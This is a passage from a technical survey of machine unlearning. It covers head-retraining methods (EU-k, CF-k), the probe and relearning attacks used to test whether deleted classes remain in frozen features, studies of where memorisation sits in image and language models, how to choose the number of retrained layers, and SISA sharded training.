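Tests on a model's outputs examine the frozen layers only through the retrained head. Anyone who has the weights can remove the head and examine the features directly, and several studies have recovered deleted classes this way. Such a recovery may not prove that the model kept anything from the deleted data, because good features can also separate classes a network has never seen.

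### A six-second change to the last layer

Jeon and colleagues used a deliberately simple method, which they call head distillation, to show how much output tests can miss. They took an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, froze everything except its output layer, and trained that layer to imitate the original model's answers with the deleted class removed. If the original model rated a picture 90% cat, 6% dog and 4% frog, and cats were the deleted class, the new target was 60% dog and 40% frog.

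Head distillation took 6.2 seconds, while the five established methods took roughly 30 to 60 times as long. All six models stopped recognising the deleted class. Head distillation's results on a membership attack were the closest to the retrained model's, and its predicted probabilities were the second closest. Its test accuracy was also comparable.

Head distillation trains on the full dataset, including the pictures it is supposed to forget, whereas EU-k and CF-k use only the retain set. Like EU-1 and CF-1, it leaves every layer before the last unchanged.

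A developer could get the same result without the six seconds of training by changing one number out of about 11 million. The output layer of such a network adds a constant to each class's score, and lowering the constant for "cat" far enough gives exactly the target probabilities for every picture. This change leaves the other layers as they were, so an output test that it passes cannot measure what those layers hold.

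### Retraining a head as the test

Jeon and colleagues next gave the unlearned models new heads, trained on a random 2% of the original data (1,000 pictures, of which about 100 would show the deleted class). They measured accuracy on new pictures of that class. The new head recognised at most 41% of them with the retrained model's features, but more than 82% with features from models unlearned by random labelling, SalUn or Bad Teacher. Random labelling trains the model on the forget set with wrong labels. SalUn does the same but updates only the weights it selects as most relevant. Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate an incompetent one on the forget set.

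The test is to retrain the head with labelled pictures of the deleted class added. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) also list an attack without those pictures, in which they train a new final layer on held-out pictures of the retained classes and check whether the deleted class reappears. This attack is the same as EU-1 except that it uses held-out pictures. They call it a weaker attack and expect it to recover 0% of the class.

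### The information difference index

A new final layer uses only the features from the layer just before it, so Jeon and colleagues defined the information difference index (IDI) to also measure the information in earlier layers. Let Y be 1 if a picture belongs to the forget set and 0 if it doesn't, and let Z_ℓ be the features at layer ℓ. The mutual information I(Z_ℓ; Y) is how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about Y. If one picture in ten is in the forget set, the mutual information ranges from 0, when the features provide no information about Y, to 0.47 bits, when they determine Y.

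The information difference (ID) of a model is its excess over the retrained model, summed over the layers:

ID(model) = Σ_ℓ [ I(Z_ℓ; Y) in the model − I(Z_ℓ; Y) in the retrained model ]

The index divides the unlearned model's excess by the original model's:

IDI = ID(unlearned model) / ID(original model)

An IDI of 1 means the features hold as much information about the forget set as the original model's do, and 0 means they hold as much as the retrained model's. A negative value means they hold less than the retrained model's, which Jeon and colleagues call over-unlearning. Head distillation scores 1 because it leaves all the features unchanged, and EU-1 and CF-1 would too. Retraining more layers can lower the score, which on CIFAR-10 was 0.53 for EU-5 and −0.35 for EU-10.

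Estimating the mutual information at a layer also involves retraining a head. Jeon and colleagues freeze the network up to that layer, then reset all the later layers and train them to distinguish the forget set from the rest. This gives a lower bound, so if the later layers train badly, the features will seem to contain less information than they do. The estimate measures only the information that a network can extract with reasonable effort. A picture's raw pixels already determine whether it shows a cat, and no unlearning method can change that.

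Because the index sums the differences across layers, too much information in one layer can cancel too little in another. Suppose the original model has 0.44 and 0.42 bits at two layers and the retrained model has 0.40 and 0.26. The original's excess is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. If a developer freezes the first layer and retrains the second, and the second drops to 0.32, the excess is 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10 and the IDI is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5. If the second layer drops to 0.22 instead, the excess is 0.04 − 0.04 = 0, so the IDI is 0 even though neither layer matches the retrained model.

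Published scores also cover only part of a network. *Erase at the Core* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) follows the original implementation and computes the index over the last three blocks of a 50-layer network. Those blocks contain nine convolutional layers in sequence, which together with the output layer are roughly the ten layers that EU-10 retrains. A score near zero for EU-10 on such a network is therefore little evidence about the layers it froze.

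### What a model that never saw the class can do

Developers build on frozen backbones because features learned from one set of pictures also distinguish between pictures in other sets. Guo and colleagues' Instagram-trained backbone worked well on scene photographs from another collection, but that does not prove it had trained on those photographs.

Lee and colleagues also found that removing classes from the training data hardly affected how useful the features were. They removed 100 of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and retrained from scratch. They then used the frozen features to classify pictures from other datasets by their nearest neighbours. Accuracy was 78.3% on everyday objects, against 80.3% with the original model's features, and 40.9% on bird species, against 43.0%.

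A probe's score is therefore informative only when compared with the score on the retrained model's features. The table makes this comparison for three studies. Gao and colleagues and Yong and colleagues trained linear probes. Habbati and colleagues used what they call prototype recovery, which averages the features of five pictures of the deleted class and assigns each new picture to the class with the nearest average. None of the three tested EU-k as an unlearning method, but EU-1 and CF-1 leave the last features unchanged, so the original model's scores are also theirs. (Batch-normalisation averages, if the developer updates them, are a small exception.)

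| Test | Deleted classes | Original model (also EU-1 and CF-1) | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (Yong and colleagues) | 1 of 10, CIFAR-10 | 98.2% | 45.1% |
| Linear probe (Gao and colleagues) | 1 of 10, CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| Linear probe (Gao and colleagues) | 3 of 10, CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 67.3% |
| Linear probe (Gao and colleagues) | 1 of 100, CIFAR-100 | 75.0% | 85.2% |
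| Linear probe (Gao and colleagues) | 10 of 100, CIFAR-100 | 75.9% | 60.9% |
| Linear probe (Gao and colleagues) | 1 of 200, TinyImageNet | 60.8% | 46.4% |
| Linear probe (Gao and colleagues) | 20 of 200, TinyImageNet | 66.1% | 30.4% |
| Prototype recovery (Habbati and colleagues) | 1 of 10, CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 41.5% |
| Prototype recovery (Habbati and colleagues) | 1 of 100, CIFAR-100 | 67.9% | 25.5% |

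In all but one row, the original features separate the deleted classes better than the retrained features do, so frozen layers usually keep some extra information about those classes. In Gao and colleagues' results, the gap is wider when more classes are deleted. But much of what a probe recovers would be there even if the network had never trained on the deleted classes. On CIFAR-10 with one class deleted, their probe recognised 77.4% of that class's images from the features of such a network.

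On CIFAR-100 with one class deleted, the retrained model scored 10 points higher than the original. Retained information cannot explain this gap. The probe may assign the deleted class's label too often. The retrained network never learned to group that class's pictures, so their features are scattered, and a probe may learn to assign anything unusual to that class. This would raise its accuracy on the deleted class and lower it on the others. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 94.7% with the retrained model's own head to 90.5% with the probe.

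Gao and colleagues stress that a probe on an unlearned model recovers nearly the original accuracy. But three of the seven unlearning methods they tested on CIFAR-10 left the deleted class less recognisable to a probe than retraining did. On CIFAR-100 with one class deleted, all seven methods did so.

Scores from different studies are not comparable. For an 18-layer network retrained without one CIFAR-10 class, the score was at most 41% with Jeon and colleagues' small heads, 45.1% with Yong and colleagues' probe, 77.4% with Gao and colleagues' probe, and 91.8% with Habbati and colleagues' logistic regression. Differences in how much data and training each probe received probably explain much of this variation. Jeon and colleagues used 2% of the data, and Yong and colleagues trained for only ten passes at a low learning rate. A score of 82% would be at least twice the retrained model's score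 on Jeon and colleagues' test, but well below it on Habbati and colleagues' test.

### Changing different weights gives the same result

Habbati and colleagues tested whether choosing the right weights to update helps a model forget. They ran three versions of random labelling that differed only in which weights could change. The first updated the half with the largest gradients on the forget set, as SalUn does, the second a random half, and the third all of them. They repeated this for ten classes and three random seeds on both CIFAR datasets.

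All three versions reduced accuracy on the deleted class to zero but left it equally easy to recover. On CIFAR-10, prototype recovery was between 93% and 94% for each, compared with 41.5% for the retrained model and 25.5% for an untrained network. On CIFAR-100, it was between 25% and 28%, about the same as for the retrained model, compared with 22.4% for an untrained network. Although prototype recovery suggests that the class is gone on CIFAR-100, the linear probe recognised 92.5% of it after the SalUn version and 87.4% after full retraining.

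Habbati and colleagues also tried the reverse of head retraining, freezing the last block and the output layer and updating only the earlier layers, which hold about a quarter of the weights. The model again stopped predicting the deleted class, but the probe still recognised 96.8% of it on CIFAR-10, against 98.0% for the SalUn version. They conclude that an objective defined on the outputs does not erase a class from the features, whichever weights it updates.

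However, their retrained models are not a fully fair reference, because each original model was trained for 182 passes through the data and each retrained one for only 40. Features cluster more tightly by class as training continues, so part of the gap in prototype recovery may come from the shorter training rather than the missing class.

### How much retrained models differ from one another

A single retrained model is a weak reference because another random start would give different features. Yong and colleagues therefore trained ten models on CIFAR-10 with one class deleted, and an eleventh as a control. They compared the models' features using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, they took the features of a set of images, subtracted the average, and computed the inner product for every pair of images. CKA is the cosine similarity between two models' tables of these products.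 It equals 1 when both models arrange the images the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale.

On the deleted class, pairs of retrained models scored between 0.777 and 0.836, and the control averaged 0.800. The original model averaged only 0.580 against the retrained models, so the features that EU-1 keeps from it are well outside the normal variation. All seven unlearning methods also fell outside that range. POUR-P is the closest of the seven to head retraining, because it changes only the last features and leaves every earlier layer as it was. A linear probe on its features recognised 83.4% of the deleted class, the highest figure among the seven.

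A model can nearly match retraining on one test and still differ from it on another. SCRUB, which trains a model to agree with the original on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set, scored 46.0% on the linear probe, close to the 45.1% from retraining. But its CKA with the retrained models was only 0.517, lower than the original model's. Yong and colleagues therefore treat their test as one-sided. A model outside the range differs from retrained models, but one inside it may still hold information that CKA does not detect.

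Lee and colleagues also report CKA, but they measure it against the original model and count a lower score as better. Their method attaches extra modules at several depths of the network and trains the features of deleted pictures to mix with those of retained ones. After they deleted 100 ImageNet classes, the unlearned model's CKA with the original was 38.7 out of 100, the lowest of any method that kept reasonable accuracy. The retrained model scored 86.2, so by that standard their method moved the features much too far. Several methods that they rank lower came closer to the retrained model's score, including two that scored 89.3 and 90.2. Changing the features far more than retraining would could itself reveal that a deletion took place.

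### How quickly a model relearns the class

An attacker can fine-tune the model on a few labelled pictures, instead of training a new head on many, and see how quickly it relearns the deleted class. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned a model on five pictures of the deleted class until it recognised 90% of new pictures of that class.

| Model | Runs that recovered the class | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes afterwards |
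|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD weakens the weights that matter most for the forget set, and POUR-D trains the whole network towards features like those of POUR-P. Models unlearned with either method relearned the class sooner than the retrained models and kept more of their accuracy on other classes, which is good evidence that they had retained something about the class. SCRUB's fast recovery is weak evidence of this, because a model with 0% accuracy on every other class may be giving the same answer for every picture. The amnesiac model did not relearn the class within the time allowed, although a linear probe recognised 74.7% of the class's pictures, far more than for the retrained model.

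Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, removed even the five pictures. Their attack needs only the unlearned model and the name of the deleted class:

1. Generate random feature vectors and let the model's head classify them.
2. For each retained class, keep the vectors the head is most confident about, with that class as their label.
3. Also keep those it is least confident about, and relabel them as the deleted class.
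4. Train the head on both groups, with all earlier layers frozen.

This can work because of how a linear head learns. One training step on vectors labelled "cat" moves the "cat" weights roughly in the direction of those vectors' average. Let μ_S be that average and μ_F the average features of real cats. Dehghani and colleagues prove that the step raises the score of real cats relative to another class, on average, if

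μ_S · μ_F + r > 0

where r is a correction that was small in their experiments. The random vectors need not resemble cats. Their average only has to point in broadly the same direction as that of real ones.

Dehghani and colleagues score the attack by the harmonic mean of R_f and R_r. R_f is the rise in accuracy on the deleted class, and R_r is 1 minus any fall in accuracy on the retained classes. The relearning score is therefore 2·R_r·R_f / (R_r + R_f). If accuracy rises from 0% to 54% on the deleted class and falls from 95% to 92% on the retained classes, the score is 2 × 0.97 × 0.54 / 1.51 = 0.69.

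A retrained model can score that high. On CIFAR-10, the attack taught retrained models to recognise an average of 32.7% of a class they had never trained on. Their highest relearning score was 0.69 on CIFAR-10 and 0.86 on CIFAR-100. Dehghani and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a model retrained without the same class, and count only the excess as evidence that something about the class remained.

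The attack recovered much more after some unlearning methods than after retraining. It recovered an average of 96.2% of the deleted CIFAR-10 class after Bad Teacher. After fine-tuning on the retain set, it recovered 32.0%, almost the same as after retraining, although fine-tuning did worse for some classes. When Dehghani and colleagues deleted ten CIFAR-100 classes together, the attack recovered 60.5% of them from the fine-tuned model and none from the retrained one. They consider the attack less reliable with several classes because it has to guess which random vectors to assign to which class.

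### Recognising a class and remembering an example

These results all concern whole classes. A probe can show that the features distinguish cats from other animals, but not that a particular picture of a cat was in the training data. Jeon et al. and Gao et al. measured accuracy on pictures that none of the models had trained on, so a high score cannot come from remembering those pictures. Gao et al. omit membership inference because they consider it irrelevant to class removal. Habbati et al. state that they did not study the deletion of single examples, and Dehghani et al. do not claim to recover any training pictures. Jeon et al. adapt their index to random removal, but their main results are for classes.

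How much this matters depends on why the data is being deleted. Suppose a company deletes all of one customer's photographs from a face recognition system. A good system can tell apart people it never trained on, because it has to work for new users. A fully retrained model would therefore probably still distinguish this customer from others, so finding that the frozen features do too would not show that the photographs left a trace. If the aim is instead to make a model unable to recognise something, the retrained model is the wrong standard, because a few labelled examples may restore the ability even after full retraining.

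The best evidence that frozen layers retain information about single examples comes from a membership attack on model outputs. Hsu and colleagues ran it after deleting half a class, and it classified far fewer of the deleted images as unseen on the EU-k model than on the fully retrained model. EU-k's new head was trained without those images, so almost any trace of them must have reached it through the frozen features.

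## Where an example's influence is stored and how many layers to retrain

When Goel and colleagues proposed EU-k and CF-k, they assumed, roughly, that networks store single examples only in their last layers. If so, retraining those layers would remove the examples even with the rest frozen. Studies of where networks memorise their training data give this assumption some support in image classifiers and very little in language models.

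Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, give a common definition of memorisation, which comes from Feldman. For a training example x with label y, it is

Pr[a model trained with x labels it y] − Pr[a model trained without x labels it y]

Suppose models label an ordinary photograph of a cat correctly 100% of the time if they trained on it and 95% of the time if they didn't. The memorisation is the difference, 0.05. If the photograph carries the wrong label "dog", models might output "dog" 100% of the time if they trained on it and 1% of the time if they didn't, so the memorisation is 0.99. Measuring this for every example takes many training runs, so researchers usually give some training examples random wrong labels instead and check which of those labels the model reproduces. A model can't infer a random label from other examples, so it must have memorised the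 ones it reproduces.

### Evidence for the last layers

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, randomised half the labels in CIFAR-100. They trained three image networks on this data for up to 1,000 passes, without weight decay or other regularisation, until they fitted nearly all the labels. Their main results come from VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers followed by three linear ones.

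They first looked at how each layer grouped the images. Even at the end of training, the early layers grouped mislabelled images by what the pictures showed. The network grouped them by their wrong labels only from about the last two convolutional layers on.

Next they rewound one layer at a time, restoring its weights from earlier in training and leaving the others unchanged. Rewinding only the last convolutional layer gave a model more than 90% as accurate on new images as the best model they got by stopping training early. Rewinding an early layer did not produce a similar recovery. In an 18-layer residual network, the effect appeared in the final two layers.

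This supports retraining late layers, but not necessarily the very last ones. The layer that mattered in VGG-16 is the fourth from the end. EU-3 would retrain the three linear layers after it, which hold more than half of the network's weights, but would freeze that layer.

The rewound weights also came from a network that had trained on the mislabelled images, though not for long enough to memorise them. Stephenson and colleagues explain that such weights contain little of the wrong labels because images that share a random label have little else in common, so their gradients largely cancel out early in training. The gradient from a correctly labelled cat image points in much the same direction as those from other cat images, so its influence would not cancel. Most deletion requests concern correctly labelled examples.

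The weights of the early layers took longer to settle than those of the late layers, even though the early layers' features hardly changed. This also counts against freezing the early layers, because their weights may still be responding to particular examples even when their features look general.

### Evidence for many layers

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave wrong labels to 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, SVHN and the handwritten-digit set MNIST. They trained two residual networks and a vision transformer for 50 passes through the data.

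In every layer, the mislabelled tenth of the data contributed about as much to the gradient as the other nine-tenths together, so no layer stood out as the one the wrong labels affected most.

Maini and colleagues then rewound one layer at a time to its earlier weights and counted how many wrong labels the network still reproduced. Rewinding the final layers made little difference, even to a point before the 30th pass, when the network had learned fewer than 20% of the wrong labels. The layers that mattered most differed between architectures, and the same layers mattered most for correctly labelled images.

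In an almost direct test of head retraining, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its initial weights, froze all the others and trained that layer on only the correctly labelled images. When the layer is the last one, this is EU-1 with the mislabelled images as the forget set. For most layers of a nine-layer network, including the last few, the model again gave nearly 100% of the mislabelled images their wrong labels. The retraining used none of those labels, so the frozen layers must have held enough information to reproduce them.

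If the wrong labels had disappeared, the result would have been less conclusive, because the reset layer might have stored them or retraining might have found a different solution that fit the clean data equally well. On MNIST, the retraining of one layer passed through a solution that reproduced over 70% of the wrong labels and ended at one that reproduced under 10%.

Maini and colleagues also switched off neurons (whole channels in convolutional layers) one at a time, most important first, until the network changed its answer for a given image. This took 5.1 neurons on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one, so memorising an image takes few neurons. Because those neurons lay in several layers, retraining only the last layers would miss many of them.

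A repeat of the retraining test used correctly labelled but unusual images instead of wrongly labelled ones. The network still classified all of these images correctly after any single layer was retrained without them. This test is closer to a real deletion request, though the network might have classified some of the images correctly even if it had never been trained on them.

### Why the two studies disagree

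| | Stephenson and colleagues | Maini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | CIFAR-100 (main results) | CIFAR-10, MNIST, SVHN |
| Randomised or wrong labels | 50% | 10% |
| Training | Up to 1,000 passes, low learning rate | 50 passes, high peak learning rate |
| Intervention | Rewind one layer | Rewind one layer, or reset it and retrain on clean data |
| Main measure | Accuracy on new images | Wrong labels still reproduced |
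| Effect of changing a late layer | Recovers most of the lost accuracy | Leaves most wrong labels in place |

The difference in measures may matter most, because a network can classify new images well and still reproduce the wrong labels it was trained on. One of Maini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks reproduced 99.3% of the wrong labels in its training data and labelled 79.3% of new images correctly. Many wrong labels could therefore have survived the recovery that Stephenson and colleagues saw.

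The amount of label noise probably matters too. When half the labels are random, fitting them may force the late layers to rearrange the features of nearly every image, and undoing that rearrangement brings a large gain. When only 10% of the labels are wrong, the network can fit them as exceptions.

Memorisation may also be gradual but become visible late. Suppose a mislabelled cat's features start at "cat", and each of 12 layers moves them a twelfth of the way to "dog". They pass the midpoint only after the sixth layer, so the wrong label would show up in the features in the second half of the network. Yet all 12 layers contributed equally, and undoing any one of them would leave the features eleven-twelfths of the way to "dog". This would explain why single layers mattered so little in Maini and colleagues' experiments. It would not explain the large effect of one layer in VGG-16, which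 must have contributed more than an equal share.

### Text classifiers

Language models show this gradual movement. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) fine-tuned four 12-layer language models on 12 text-classification tasks, with 15% of the training examples mislabelled. They reset between one and 12 consecutive layers to their pretrained weights, froze the others, and retrained the reset layers on the correctly labelled examples. In a second test, they replaced those layers with the corresponding ones from a model fine-tuned on the correct labels.

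Changing a single layer removed less than 15% of the memorised labels in most cases, relative to changing all 12. Dankers and Titov looked closely at how one of the models, OPT-125M, judged whether one sentence follows from another and whether a film review is positive. In both tasks, removing the wrong labels completely required changing seven to ten layers.

The position of the layers also mattered. Swapping in clean versions of the bottom six layers kept the mislabelled examples from moving to the wrong class in all 12 tasks, but swapping the top six did so in only a few. EU-6 would therefore probably fail on most of these tasks, even though it retrains the top half of the layers.

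Later layers mattered more in tasks where the model generalised well to new examples, such as sorting questions by topic, so retraining only the head should work better on those tasks than on ones the model finds hard. In a 24-layer model, the middle layers mattered more than the late ones.

### Text that a model can recite

A language model can also memorise whole passages. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Pythia models with between 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Pythia is a family of open models with published training data and checkpoints. A passage counted as memorised if the model, given the first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly.

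At a series of checkpoints, Eichin and colleagues simulated a training step and calculated how much each piece of training text changed the loss on a memorised passage. That change is

−‖g‖ · ‖u‖ · cos θ

where g is the gradient of the loss on the passage (averaged over the step), u is the list of amounts that the step subtracts from the weights because of the training text, and θ is the angle between g and u. A negative value means that the text helped the model learn the passage. The total is a sum over weights, so it splits exactly into a contribution from each layer.

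The contributions were spread across the model, but the lower layers learned most. Eichin and colleagues checked this by zeroing the tiny fraction of internal weights with the strongest influence. The model stopped reproducing almost all of the sampled passages, while its loss on other text hardly changed.

Their results also suggest a problem for head fine-tuning, which relies on further training to make the model forget. Passages that occurred more than five times in the training data faded as the model trained on other text, unless they were repeated. But they faded mainly in the lower layers, which head fine-tuning freezes. Passages that occurred five times or fewer hardly faded at all, and people who ask for their data to be deleted will often be asking about these rarer passages.

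Pythia's developers did not publish the optimiser's internal state, so Eichin and colleagues estimated part of each update and left out another part. They sampled only 32 passages per group, and they say the findings may not hold for larger models, images or wrong labels. Still, two studies that used different methods on different kinds of memorisation both point to the lower layers.

### Retraining only the top of a transformer

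These findings give little reason to expect that retraining the top layers of a transformer will remove the influence of individual examples. Few studies have tested this directly. Pawelczyk and colleagues got mixed results with GPT-2 and suspected that resetting the last layers had damaged the model's ability to generate text.

The reset that Dankers and Titov used should avoid that damage, because it returns layers to their pretrained weights instead of random ones. If the forget set appeared only in the fine-tuning data, it had no influence on the pretrained weights. Resetting every layer to those weights and fine-tuning again on the retain set is then equivalent to full retraining, and it is often practical. This doesn't work for a developer who has to delete part of the pretraining data, because the pretrained weights were trained on it.

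Other unlearning methods for language models also update only some layers, but they don't default to the last ones. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) resets and repairs weights in selected layers of Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, and picks the layers by trying several options. *KUDA* (2026) found that the choice of layers strongly affects the result, and that deeper layers are not better. Its best results came from layers whose feed-forward parts appeared to store the knowledge.

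*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) suppressed features linked to hazardous cybersecurity knowledge at six depths of Google's Gemma-2B-it, one layer at a time. The effect was strongest at layer 3 and shrank with depth. This is weak evidence about where the knowledge is stored, because a change at an earlier layer passes through more of the layers that follow.

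Unlearning can also leave the lower layers almost unchanged even when they aren't frozen. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's features before and after unlearning in five languages. The features were nearly the same for the first two-thirds of the layers and then diverged sharply. The paper concludes that unlearning mostly changed how the model turns its knowledge into output and left the knowledge itself largely intact. Head retraining guarantees that the lower layers' features stay the same, because those layers are frozen.

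### What decides k

Papers that use EU-k and CF-k often set k by convention. Hsu and colleagues followed the code that Goel and colleagues released, and Qiao and colleagues chose the final layer "for implementation convenience". Neither reason relates to the data being deleted, although the right k depends heavily on it.

Retraining one layer can be enough to match a fully retrained model's predictions when a whole class is deleted, but deleting scattered examples may require retraining far more layers. When *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* deleted 500 images from one CIFAR-10 class and retrained the last three layers, the model got 0.12% of the deleted images wrong, compared with 9.28% for a fully retrained model.

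The share of a model's weights in its last k layers depends on the architecture. In the 18-layer network that Hsu and colleagues used, the final layer and the last two residual blocks hold at least three-quarters of the weights, by my count, but retraining them still left the model far too accurate on the deleted half of a class. A transformer's layers are all about the same size, so retraining the last two of 12 covers only about a sixth of their weights.

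A layer's share of the weights isn't a reliable guide to how much it memorises either. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) measured memorisation in each layer of a small network trained on unlabelled images. The sixth layer added the most memorisation, although the seventh and eighth each had twice as many weights.

It also matters how far the frozen layers moved while training on the data. If fine-tuning changed only the last three layers of a pretrained model, then k = 3 gives exact unlearning for the fine-tuning data. If every layer changed, a developer who saved the starting weights W₀ can measure how far the frozen ones moved. With E(S) for the frozen weights after training on all the data and E(R) for their retrained counterparts,

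‖E(S) − E(R)‖ ≤ ‖E(S) − W₀‖ + ‖E(R) − W₀‖

Computing the last term requires retraining, but it is probably close to the one before it when the deletion is small. Little movement therefore suggests a small gap, but a lot of movement is inconclusive because the retain set may have caused nearly all of it. Even a small gap can reveal a deleted example, as the hospital's weight of 0.1 did.

Raising k lowers accuracy and takes more computing time. The drop in accuracy was slight on CIFAR-10, where Goel and colleagues had tens of thousands of images to retrain with. It is larger when the retain set is small, because the reset layers have less to learn from. It can be severe when layers of a pretrained model are reset to random values, because the developer's own data cannot replace what those layers learned in pretraining.

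### Choosing k without a retrained model

The most useful check on k, the number of final layers retrained, is a trial run before anyone requests a deletion. The developer picks a random sample of training examples, runs head retraining without them for several values of k, and compares each resulting model's error on the sample with its error on new examples of the same kind. A fully retrained model is trained on neither set, so its error should be about the same on both, and a clear gap after head retraining means that k is too small.

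In the experiment with 500 deleted images, the model's error after head retraining was 0.12% on the deleted images and 10.13% on test images. The fully retrained model's errors were 9.28% and 9.78%, but the gap between the first two figures is enough to show that three layers were too few.

A rehearsal of this kind can miss small differences, because with 500 examples and an error rate near 10%, chance alone often shifts the measured error by a percentage point or two. Five photographs of one person are far too few for the check, so the developer has to assume that the k chosen for a large sample also suits a small request. The check doesn't work for class removal, because a model that never predicts the deleted class misclassifies both the training images and new images of that class.

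A developer could instead plant wrong labels in a trial training run and raise k until the model stops reproducing them. The developer knows the target rate in advance. For example, a ten-class model with a 9% error rate, spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, should give any particular wrong label about 1% of the time. The trial run takes as much compute as one full retraining, but is needed only once. The method's weakness is that models memorise wrong labels much more strongly than ordinary examples. Dankers and Titov warn that real memorised examples may behave differently.

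Methods that need less compute pick the layers where the forget set has the largest gradients, or where a probe first detects it. Dankers and Titov tested localisation methods on models in which only two known layers had trained on the wrong labels. Resetting or swapping layers identified one of the two almost every time, but gradients and probes did so a little over 60% of the time. Even correctly locating an example's influence may not show which layers to change. Dankers and Titov cite a study by Hase and colleagues in which success at editing a fact was unrelated to the layers that a localisation method had picked.

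None of these measurements shows how far the frozen weights are from the values full retraining would give them. A value of k that passes the rehearsal can still leave traces that a stronger membership attack, or someone with access to the weights, could detect. Without a separate guarantee for the frozen layers, ruling this out requires retraining every layer the deleted data helped to train.

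## Comparison with methods that restart from saved checkpoints

Head retraining resets the last layers to random weights and leaves the other layers as they were at the end of training. Restarting from a checkpoint returns every layer to an earlier point in training. If the developer saved the checkpoint before training first used the forget set, its weights hold no information about that data, and rerunning the rest of training without the forget set is exact unlearning.

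Ordinary training rarely leaves a useful clean checkpoint, meaning one saved before the model trained on any of the forget set. A run of 30 passes uses every example in the first pass, so a randomly chosen example first appears half a pass in, on average. Restarting just before that point saves a sixtieth of the work. Language model pretraining often uses each document only once, which raises the average saving for one document to half. For nine random documents, the earliest appears about a tenth of the way through on average, so the saving falls to a tenth. Developers can either arrange training so that clean checkpoints exist, or restart from a checkpoint already trained on the forget set and try to limit the forget set's remaining influence.

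### Sharded training with saved slices

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, arrange the training in advance. Their method is called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It is a form of the data splitting described earlier, with checkpoints added:

1. Split the training data at random into S shards, and give each shard its own model. The models never exchange information.
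2. Split each shard into R slices.
3. Train the shard's model on slice 1 and save a checkpoint. Continue training on slices 1 and 2 and save another, and so on until the model has trained on the whole shard.
4. To classify an input, run all S models and take a majority vote.
5. To delete an example, find its shard and slice, load the checkpoint saved just before that slice, and repeat the remaining stages without the example.

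SISA is exact because the result has the same distribution as if the developer had run the whole procedure without the example. However, that procedure would also produce a sharded system, which can be much less accurate than one model trained on all the data.

With 10 shards, one deletion means retraining one model on a tenth of the data. Handling ten requests one at a time takes about as much computation as one full retraining, compared with ten full retrainings if everything is retrained after each request. The advantage is smaller if the developer can wait and process the ten together. The requests then affect about 6.5 different shards on average, by the earlier formula, so retraining those shards takes only about a third less computation than one full retraining.

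Slicing saves less than sharding because the early stages, which the developer can skip, take the least computation. With four slices of equal size and the same number of passes per stage, the stages take 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of computation, 10 in total. A deletion from slice 1 repeats all 10 units, and deletions from slices 2, 3 and 4 repeat 9, 7 and 4. The average is 7.5, or 75% of the shard's training. Bourtoule and colleagues show that the average share with R slices is 2/3 + 1/(3R), so the speed-up for a single deletion is at most 1.5-fold, however many slices are used.

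"Machine Unlearning" reports that SISA, with 20 shards and 50 slices, was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 deletions from a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from SVHN. It lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on each dataset. The paper also reports that sharding stops saving time once the number of deletions reaches about three times the number of shards. With 20 shards, that is about 60 deletions, which would affect about 95% of the shards if chosen at random.

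SISA loses much more accuracy on harder tasks. Splitting ImageNet into 20 shards leaves each model with about 64 images per class. For 39 deletions, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining, and its top-five accuracy was 19 percentage points lower. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models Through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (Gogineni and Nadimi, 2025) tested SISA with 8 shards and 4 slices on CIFAR-10 after deleting one class. An 18-layer network scored 67.0% on the remaining classes, against 73.6% for full retraining. An 11-layer network of another design scored 61.2%, against 77.2% for full retraining.

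A developer who can predict which people will request deletion can reduce the amount of retraining by putting those people's data in separate small shards or in the last slices. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that this could make the model less fair, because members of groups that the model disadvantages may be the most likely to request deletion.

### Frozen backbones inside the shards

Starting each shard's model from pretrained weights recovers much of the accuracy lost to sharding. When Bourtoule and colleagues adapted an ImageNet-trained network to CIFAR-100 with 10 shards, the accuracy gap to an unsharded model was about 4 points. Freezing the pretrained weights also makes the checkpoints smaller, since the developer has to save only the weights still being trained.

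Bannihatti Kumar, Gangadharaiah and Roth (2022), in *Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP*, tested two variants of SISA on BERT with five shards. SISA-FC freezes BERT and trains only new layers on top of it, so it amounts to head retraining within each shard. Its unlearning is exact for the head's own training data. SISA-A trains adapters, small modules inserted in every block of the network that hold 1–5% of its weights.

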